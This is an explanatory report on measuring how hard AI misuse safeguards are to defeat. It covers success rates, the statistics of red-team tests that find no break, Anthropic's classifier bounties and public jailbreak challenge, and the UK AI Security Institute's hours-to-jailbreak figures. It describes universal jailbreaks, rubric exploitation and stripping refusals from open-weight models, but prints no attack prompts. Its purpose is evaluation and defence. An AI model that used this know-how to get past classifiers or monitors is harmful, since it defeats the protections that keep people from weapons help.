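# Estimating how hard AI safeguards are to defeat, and what red teams can show

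## What it means to say that an AI safeguard is hard to defeat

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop users from getting harmful help from an AI system. A large language model that can explain immunology to a student may also be able to help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer who wants to sell the first service needs a way to withhold the second. A determined enough attacker may get past almost any safeguard. The practical questions are how much skilled time, money and access the attacker would need, and whether the people who would do harm have that much. Developers, governments and outside researchers try to estimate this by asking people to attack the safeguards. They have very few real attacks against which to check their estimates, a shortage that the engineers and guards who protect nuclear sites have faced for much longer.

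### The layers around a hosted model

Most of this work concerns hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, so users reach them only through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore put several barriers between the user and the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical developer. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level.) Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. A classifier, which is a separate model, screens every request before the main model receives it, and another screens the answer before the user sees it. The developer suspends, then warns, then bans users who keep sending suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. Identity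 checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban. The developer also pays outsiders for jailbreaks they report, and retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks.

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, keep a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards keep the person out, and maintenance safeguards, such as bounties and patching, keep the other two working as attacks change. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists a more radical safeguard, which is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge.

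An attacker needs different things to get past each layer. Getting past refusal training and classifiers takes ingenuity, while getting around a ban takes a new account and perhaps a false identity. A test that turns off bans so that participants can concentrate on the model therefore measures only part of what a real attacker would face. Clymer and colleagues accept this and propose a separate test of how long bans delay an attacker. The developer then adds that time to the main result. Few evaluations do this. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, current tests largely examine model-level safeguards and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

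A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a function that turns any question into a new input to which the model responds as it would without safeguards. The function must be automatable or trivial for a person to carry out, so someone who has it doesn't need to work out a new jailbreak for each request. A red team is a group of people or automated systems that the developer or an outside body assigns to look for jailbreaks so that the weaknesses become known.

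What a red team can show depends heavily on whether it adapts. An adaptive team studies the particular safeguard and changes its methods in response, while other teams run a fixed list of known tricks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a large-scale test of known methods. Its team catalogued more than 60 common jailbreaks, built tools to combine them automatically, and ran them against the flagship models of four companies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted everything in the test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 fell to numerous universal jailbreaks. This shows conclusively that known methods can defeat the safeguards on the two weak models. For the two strong models, it rules out success by attackers who make the least effort and only copy methods already in circulation, but it doesn't show what an adaptive attacker could do in a month.

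### Success rate, effort and harm

People who call a safeguard "hard to defeat" may mean that a single attempt rarely succeeds, that an attacker must spend a lot of effort before the first success, or that little harm follows once the safeguard has failed. A safeguard can meet any one of these descriptions without meeting the others.

Researchers most often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a safeguard. The number means little without a description of the test behind it, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show in detail. It depends on the number of tries, since a request that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with a probability of about 98%. It depends on the choice of requests. Chu and colleagues had compiled 160 supposedly harmful requests, among them a question about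 how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work, and models complied with 31% to 52% of the set with no jailbreak at all. And it depends on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer counts as a success. If a judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, then a true success rate of α will on average appear as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

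Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both actually fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) concludes that without validated judges and repeated complete runs, readers should treat a difference between two success rates as a description of only those particular runs.

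The case for measuring effort goes back at least to Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. Engineers who study reliability ask how long a machine runs before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues wanted a similar measure for security and found that clock time would not serve, because a computer that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. They put the attacker's effort in its place, by which they meant some combination of money, elapsed time, experience and ability. If E is the effort that an attacker spends before the next breach, then the security of the system is the function

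R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that it withstands an attack on which someone spends effort e. If R(100 hours) were 0.9 for some safeguard, nine in ten attackers of the stated kind would still be outside after 100 hours. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models and compares jailbreak strategies at equal attacker spend, with computation as the currency.

Effort and success rate can give opposite impressions of how hard a safeguard is to defeat. A crude method that works once in a thousand tries takes an attacker only one evening if a script can send a thousand requests overnight without getting banned. A method that works nine times in ten may have taken a skilled team three months to find. That high success rate applies only to someone who already has the method, and anyone else still has to find it. Effort also needs to be measured beyond the first success,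 because an attacker who needs 50 answers and must find a new trick for each is in a much worse position than one whose first trick works 50 times. Clymer and colleagues therefore have each red-teamer produce a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent.

Red teams can observe harm even less directly. Littlewood and colleagues noted that breaches differ in value and that the attacker's gain need not equal the owner's loss. In AI, the closest routine measure is the quality of the model's answer. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, an answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of an answer from the same kind of model without safeguards. This threshold excludes jailbreaks that produce only vague or garbled text, but it doesn't show whether the answer would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. Clymer and colleagues therefore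 have experts on the threat separately estimate the damage from a successful act of misuse, and GovAI recommends that developers report both how easily someone can bypass a safeguard and how the model performs afterwards.

### Why there are so few data

Nobody can measure how often safeguards against catastrophic misuse fail by counting failures, as an insurer counts house fires, because few people want to cause mass harm, fewer try, and those who try hide it. Littlewood and colleagues advised other researchers to begin with systems of modest security, reasoning that only those are breached often enough to study. The safeguards around the most dangerous capabilities of AI models are highly secure by comparison, and have too few known breaches to study in this way.

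Attacks may also succeed without the system's owner noticing, as Littlewood and colleagues pointed out. Jailbreaks are especially hard to notice because the only trace is a conversation in the logs that the classifiers have, by assumption, failed to flag. An absence of known misuse could therefore mean that the safeguards work, that nobody has tried to defeat them, or that attackers have succeeded undetected.

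The limited data available go out of date. A developer who retrains classifiers every day or replaces the model every few months is no longer running the system that an earlier red team attacked, and attackers also have new methods. For this reason, the AI Security Institute advises developers to plan regular reassessment.

Perhaps the hardest problem is that one attacker's work can reduce the effort others need, so we can't consider attackers one at a time. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak on a forum, the effort everyone else needs can drop from weeks to minutes that same afternoon. An average of past effort would not predict such a drop. Clymer and colleagues observe that many people look for jailbreaks out of curiosity, so the person who posts one may not intend any harm. Littlewood and colleagues found that breaches of ordinary computer systems also come in clusters, because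 some weaknesses make many further breaches easy after the first.

### What a test without a break can rule out

Since real attacks are so scarce, the main evidence is often that a red team tried and failed. Elementary statistics puts a limit on what can follow from this, even under generous assumptions. Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that outcome is (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p is hard to reconcile with the result if it would produce an unbroken run of failures less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on p is the solution of

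(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the solution is about 3/n. After 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. When a trial found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. These questions all apply to red teams too.

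The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. Suppose a red team spends 3,000 hours on a safeguard and finds no breaks, and that breaks occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of such a clean test is e^(−3000λ), which is about 5% if λ is 1/1,000, so the test cannot rule out a rate of one break per 1,000 hours. If real attackers together spend 5,000 hours on the same safeguard, they would average five breaks at that rate. The probability that they find at least one is 1 − e^(−5), or about 99%, so the clean test is compatible with near-certain failure in use.

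It is also compatible with much happier outcomes, as the following figures from the same formula make clear.

| True rate of breaks | Chance of a clean 3,000-hour test | Chance that attackers succeed within 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 5% | 99% |
| 1 per 4,300 hours | 50% | 69% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 74% | 39% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 97% | 5% |

To show from hours alone, with 95% confidence, that these attackers had at most a 5% chance of success, a developer would need a clean test of about 290,000 hours, some 58 times as long as the attackers' own effort. No red team is likely to test for that long. The developer could argue that an hour of expert red-teaming is worth many hours of a typical attacker's time, but the test provides no evidence for any such ratio. Assuming a ratio of ten would by itself lower the upper bound on the attackers' chance from 99% to 39%,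 because their 5,000 hours would count as 500.

### Why red-team hours are not independent trials

The calculation so far has assumed that every hour of attack has the same chance of success. Littlewood and colleagues examined when a constant rate is a fair assumption for software failures, and found that the chance of failure must not drift over time and successive inputs must not depend much on one another. Attackers violate both conditions. They learn, so the fiftieth hour may be far more productive than the first. They also abandon lines of attack that have stopped producing results, which has the opposite effect. They may talk to each other, and they may invent a kind of attack that nobody had imagined when they began.

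How the hours are divided among people also matters, since two teams can report the same total when one used many people briefly and the other used a few people for much longer. If the 3,000 hours came from 100 people who spent 30 hours each, the test provides a fair amount of information about what similar people achieve in 30 hours, but none about what any of them would achieve in 300. If all 100 started with the same published tricks, the test provides less information about even those 30 hours than 100 independent attempts would.

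Red-team hours are also not a random sample of attackers' hours. A red team obeys the law and stops when the contract ends, while a criminal may buy a stolen identity or a finished jailbreak, and may have months to work. On the other hand, a professional red-teamer may know much more about language models than a lone would-be poisoner does. The safety case of Clymer and colleagues relies on the premise that the red team's members are on average more competent than the novices the developer fears, with comparable resources and good reasons to try hard. This premise is reasonable for novices but would be much harder to defend if the attacker were a state's intelligence service.

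Even the count of hours is uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports on a bounty programme at the AI developer Anthropic, estimates the total from the times at which requests arrived, calibrated with a survey of participants' self-reported hours. The researchers warn that such reports may overstate the time people spent, and that heavy traffic may come from a script rather than a person.

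### Tests that stop before anything happens

If a red-teamer gives up after 30 hours, we still learn that this person needed more than 30 hours to defeat the safeguard. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The standard treatment records a time for each subject and whether the event happened then or observation merely stopped. Dropping the unfinished cases biases the result badly. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how long exceptions survive in the rules of security detectors, points out that, in its own data, averaging only the completed durations discards the fact that the other exceptions lasted at least as long as they were observed.

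An invented example shows how large the error can be. Ten people attack a safeguard. One breaks it after 10 hours, another after 20, and the other eight stop at 40 hours without success. The average over the two successes is 15 hours. But the group spent 350 hours in total for two breaks, so if the rate is constant, the best estimate is one break per 175 hours, more than ten times that average. The median effort is unknown because fewer than half of the group succeeded. When nobody succeeds, the data can give only an upper bound on the rate, such as 3/n.

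Methods for censored data assume that, among subjects who are alike in everything the model takes into account, the time at which observation stops is independent of the time at which the event would have happened. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) states this assumption formally. A test that ends for everyone when the budget runs out may satisfy it, but a bounty programme probably does not, because people leave when they like. If the weakest participants get discouraged and drop out first, the safeguard will look weaker than it is, because the method assumes they would have done as well as those who stayed. If the strongest leave early for better-paid work, the safeguard will look stronger than it is. The log records that participants left, but not whether they were discouraged or had found other work.

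### Successes and failures as evidence

A red team's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that any system is secure, because one that has not yet been breached may still be breached later. Formal proofs cannot establish security either, because they rely on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do.

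When a red team breaks a safeguard, it proves that a weakness exists, provided that someone has checked the answer rather than relying on an automated judge. It also puts an upper bound on the effort that team needed. If three people got through in 40 hours, 40 hours were enough for those three, given what they knew at the start. Another team might need 400 hours or never think of the idea, and someone who has been told the method might need ten minutes. The success does not show the average effort required or how much harm would follow. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related distinction between red teaming as an "existence proof", which they consider valuable, and red teaming as measurement, which has to meet much stricter conditions.

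A failed attack shows little about how hard a safeguard is to defeat unless we make assumptions about who tried. Herley's argument applies to predictions with no time limit, such as "This safeguard is secure," which can never be confirmed. It leaves room for a more limited claim, such as "People with this much skill, who spend at most 200 hours, will get past these layers less than one time in 20." A test can refute that claim, and a long enough run of failed attacks can support it. The AI Security Institute recommends something similar when it asks developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them. Failed attacks support the claim only to the extent that the red team resembles those attackers in skill, patience and what they are willing to do, and more hours from the same red team cannot establish that resemblance.

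## Anthropic's bounties and public challenge against its classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has paid outsiders to attack one kind of safeguard in several campaigns, first in private, then in public, then in private again. The attackers, prizes, rules and the safeguard itself changed between campaigns. This makes the results hard to compare, but also shows how much test conditions affect the outcome.

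The safeguard is a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe how they trained them. They began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to allow, such as the properties of household chemicals, and to block, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for every category. The researchers produced more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they used a model to generate further attacks. They also added harmless material from other sources to teach the classifiers what not to block.

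The classifier for answers works while the model is still writing. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

the probability that the complete answer will be harmful (y = 1) given only its first k tokens. Training penalises a wrong estimate at every k, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

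Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They reason that an untrained person trying to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would not help much.

### The private bounty

Anthropic ran its first campaign through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Some were professors or professional red-teamers and others were motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants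 tried to make the model answer ten forbidden questions. The top prize was $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten, with smaller sums for partial success.

To grade the answers, the researchers put the questions to a model without safeguards and used its answers to generate a rubric for each question, listing the technical details that kept recurring. A language model then counted how many of these details appeared in each answer a participant extracted. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more.

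None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant passed on only six across all their reports. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

The widely quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate of the time participants spent. The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is still compatible, by the rule of three, with a rate as high as about one per 1,600 hours.

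The count of zero also depends on the exclusion of one report that appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered, and they excluded the report because they attributed the failure to the deployment. This is fair if the aim is to judge the classifiers alone, but an attacker would still have had the answers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts jailbreaks that result from infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

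The grading was also a weak point. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the rubric, for instance with answers that earned points through sheer length. They believe the rubric greatly overrated the usefulness of many passing answers, in which case the scores understate the safeguard's strength, but they concede that the rubric could err in either direction. The result also depended on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a set of ten easier questions might well have produced a universal jailbreak.

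To connect these scores to harm, the researchers modelled a weapons project as a series of steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. If the project needed detailed answers at all ten of ten steps, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers call the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a method that works on one question may well work on the next. A real attacker could also retry a failed step.

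The system in this test would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The campaign therefore showed that a very strict filter could withstand attacks from these people for about 26 hours each, but not that a filter practical enough to deploy could do the same.

### A usable version and an automated test

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. They expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers from a smaller, cheaper model. They used this version to guard a newer Claude model against questions about chemical weapons and checked it mainly with automated tests.

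In its February 2025 announcement, Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against the model without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions, where false alarms matter most to legitimate users.

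The test included some kinds of attack that were absent from the training data, which made it more demanding than a test using only familiar attacks. But its prompts were fixed, not adapted in response to the safeguards. Another check had the same limitation. The researchers ran a sample of participants' bounty prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With refusal training alone, about 14% obtained a passing answer. Adding the classifier for requests lowered this to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. An improved system for the bounty's subject matter did better still and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, but the researchers point out that participants had not aimed their prompts at that system.

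### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system with these classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and participants saw immediately whether an automated grader had passed an answer. Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two had passed without a universal method. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and eventually paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

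More than 339 people probably tried. Anthropic's later safeguards report describes the 339 as those who got past the classifiers on the first question, which would leave out everyone who tried and failed on that question.

The same report gives the winners' effort as 33 hours or more each, with a mean of 50. That mean leaves out everyone who failed, an error that methods for censored data are designed to prevent. Participants spent 3,700 hours in total, which is about 925 hours for each full pass and 3,700 for the one clearly universal jailbreak. But at most 112 people can have spent 33 hours or more, so at least two-thirds of the 339 participants stopped before reaching the fastest winner's time. We therefore can't tell whether success was rare because few people had the skill or because few had the patience.

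The jailbreaks also took more work to apply to new questions than the word "universal" suggests. Participants who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker has no grader and could check an answer only by following its instructions. The winning method might not have counted as universal under the stricter definition that Clymer and colleagues use, which requires that moving to a new question be trivial.

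The answers lost some detail as well. Across the eight questions, passing answers averaged about 69% of the unguarded model's points, though on one question they scored slightly higher than it did. Participants moved on once they passed, so the average doesn't measure how good their answers could have become.

The private bounty involved more hours of work than the challenge and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible even if we ignore the differences between the systems. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a campaign of 4,720 hours still has a 28% chance of finding none. The challenge proved that this system had a universal jailbreak and that a small team could find it within a week, which the bounty had not ruled out.

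### The second generation

Anthropic then prepared classifiers for production. It warned that they might be less robust than those in the challenge because they were smaller and it aimed for fewer false alarms. It launched another private bounty on a version it had not yet released. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that this bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", all of which it could remedy, but it gave no count.

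*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reports fuller figures for four designs. The first follows the original plan of separate classifiers for requests and answers. The second uses an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with its request. The third saves compute by screening all traffic with a small classifier and passing about 10% to a larger one. The fourth, used in production, has a probe as its first stage, which is a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing. The probe adds almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

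The researchers called an attack "high-risk" if it passed on at least six of eight questions. To pass, an answer again needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that passed on all eight | High-risk attacks per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.009 |
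| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 |

The four universal jailbreaks of the original design took an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production design, and its only high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. During a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the production design flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% more computation.

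The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is much less certain. If the production design had been no better than the original plan, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had been no better than the two-stage design, a result this good would have occurred nearly half the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence, since a test of this size would have found none about a third of the time even under the original plan. These calculations probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat attempts as independent, which they are not.

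Anthropic also changed the rules between campaigns. For the two later designs, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, raised the top prize to $35,000, and reduced the reward for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The samples should have made participants more efficient. The lower partial rewards may have discouraged them from reporting an attack that worked on six questions, the result the researchers were counting. The designs also protected different Claude models, although the researchers expect this to matter little.

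The meaning of "universal" also became less clear. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions, but its reported count of zero includes only attacks that got past them on all eight. The one high-risk attack on the production design succeeded on at least six, so it was universal by the written definition.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage design in 569,000 attempts, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is perhaps the best evidence on what a bounty can miss. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its automated attack, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, had defeated classifier systems that had withstood long human testing.

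Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can still make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the effect of two attack methods on a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without either method, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two methods worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

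### How the rules shape the result

Anthropic runs an ongoing bounty for jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. It pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

The value of such a prize to an attacker depends on the chance of winning it. In 2025, when the maximum was $26,000, Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who found a jailbreak in 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. Averaged over the estimated hours of all participants, including those who won nothing, the private bounty paid about $20 an hour and the public challenge about $15. Someone with a well-paid job had little financial reason to enter, or to continue after a discouraging first week. A larger prize might attract better attackers or keep them working longer, and the same safeguard would then look weaker.

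Prizes also influence what people look for. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the first bounty were paid once an answer had half the detail of the unguarded model's, and that they might have found more powerful attacks if they had had a reason to continue. The later campaigns therefore paid 5% extra for each additional answer that reached 75% of that detail.

Anthropic grades the submissions itself, at its sole discretion. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this gives developers a reason to understate what attackers achieve, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for them. They want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear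 appeals. Anthropic's publications don't suggest that it hides failures, since it announced the winners of its own challenge and disclosed the experts' success against the two-stage design, but outsiders can't check how it distinguishes a universal jailbreak from a borderline one.

None of these campaigns measured how much account bans would slow an attacker. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a copy of the guarded model to attack. For the 2026 figures, the researchers counted only attempts by users whose requests the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other things. An ordinary customer with such a record could expect an investigation. Attacks are easier in the campaigns than in real life because participants don't face this risk and because they receive feedback.

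Recruitment probably has the opposite effect. A company that selects people for their ethical judgement leaves out those who would do harm, and if it also requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), it may lose some of the best legitimate attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite hostile reactions to a similar bounty at OpenAI, including one from a person in the field who thought the NDA was too much to ask. The public challenge avoided this selection but lasted only a week.

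Finally, a bounty reveals only the jailbreaks that participants choose to submit. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may save it for a campaign that pays more, post it online for attention or sell it. Anthropic hires firms to watch black markets for such sales, and has said that a market price above the bounty could undermine the programme. It also planned to check the bounty traffic with its monitoring classifiers, which can be slower and more powerful than those that block answers in real time. This might reveal a jailbreak that a participant didn't report, unless the monitoring missed it too.

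### What bounties borrow from software security

Bounties come from software security, as does coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a weakness privately, gives the company a limited time to fix it and then publishes. Since 1988 CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has received such reports and arranged fixes among the companies affected. In *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examine how far this approach can help with AI safeguards and suggest principles for bounty and disclosure programmes. They warn that without such principles developers might mishandle the reports they receive, according to the trade magazine Professional Security.

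Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting weaknesses and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

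Classifiers differ most clearly from ordinary software in how they are repaired. An engineer can often correct the faulty lines in a program and then confirm that the attack no longer works, but a classifier has no faulty lines to correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that machine-learning models are shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses are often harder to pin down, even though they can be easy to exploit. Developers can retrain a classifier on examples of a jailbreak, but this only makes similar attacks less likely to succeed.

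Anthropic tested whether training a classifier on earlier attacks would help it stop later ones, using about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty. It split the prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a new classifier on those. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier took less than an hour to train and one or two hours to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. False alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, a side effect that a fix to ordinary software need not have. Anthropic expected to need weeks or months to respond to attacks that reveal a more fundamental weakness.

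Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong tool for jailbreaks because it thinks fixes require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic's figures give each side some support, since the company could quickly suppress variations on known attacks but had no quick fix for a new kind. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. Developers can update a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas fixes to most software have to wait for users to install them.

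Publishing a jailbreak is also more dangerous than publishing most software flaws. After a developer retrains its classifiers, a variation on the method may still get through, or the original may work on another company's model. The evidence that a jailbreak worked can also include instructions for a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers warn governments and other developers, and describe their findings in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Anthropic has opened a channel without an NDA for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, but its bounty for biological threats still forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. The public therefore depends largely on Anthropic to learn how often participants in that bounty find jailbreaks.

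## The UK AI Security Institute's count of hours to a jailbreak

Anthropic's campaigns measured how outsiders fared against its own classifiers under rules it set. The UK's AI Security Institute can compare safeguards across companies because the same government team attacks those of several developers. Its main measure is the time its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) contains the institute's first published set of these times. The specialists pose as attackers, and most of the published times measure how long they took to develop a universal jailbreak that makes the model answer forbidden requests about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. Each time is one observed value of what Littlewood and colleagues call E, the effort before a breach, for an unusually skilled attacker.

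By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. All of them would therefore get the same pass-or-fail score, but the number of hours it took to find each jailbreak can at least provide a ranking.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The most widely quoted comparison is between biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, a specialist needed ten minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Once attacked, the earlier system complied with 98% of the harmful requests and the later one with 89%. Ministers presented the increase in time as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in the UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture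 yet*.

The institute doesn't name the two systems or say whether the same company made both. If different companies made them, some of the gap reflects how much each company spends on safeguards rather than progress over six months. The institute also points out that the compliance rates count answers regardless of whether the information is accurate or a novice could use it. A jailbreak with 89% compliance could therefore be much less helpful to a poisoner than one with 98%, or just as helpful.

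### Differences between domains, providers and types of access

Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, presented the same comparison in a talk published that month. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, added that on one model his team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. On recent models from different providers, the time for biological misuse ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The AI Security Institute also compares a well-defended closed model, which took five hours, with an open-weight model, which took 20 minutes. (Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it on their own computers.)

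The institute gives two reasons for the gap between domains. Companies build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for only one category of misuse. Some categories also have few innocent uses, so a developer can block them strictly without annoying many customers. Coverage is uneven even within a category, and the specialists found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Davies thinks this unevenness explains why outsiders get contradictory impressions. A developer can truthfully report that a model resists requests about biological weapons while people on social media post other harmful answers from it.

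Open-weight models are easier to attack because the attacker controls the whole system. The attacker can remove the trained refusals with cheap, basic techniques and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. Filtering the training data is one safeguard that remains after release. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that filtering worked well and selectively for open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo it.

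The longer time is five hours in all three of these comparisons. If that figure came from the same test each time, the comparisons are based on only three models and four timings.

### What the institute credits for the gains

Davies and the AI Security Institute credit progress in safeguards to deliberate investment by some companies, such as additional safety training, separate classifiers like Anthropic's, and organised efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Davies says that when he entered the field, people hoped more intelligent models would recognise attempts at manipulation and refuse, but that the evidence so far doesn't support this as the main source of progress.

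Their statistical evidence comes from a public competition, in which differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. This counts against the idea that capability protects a model, but the data don't include how much any company invested.

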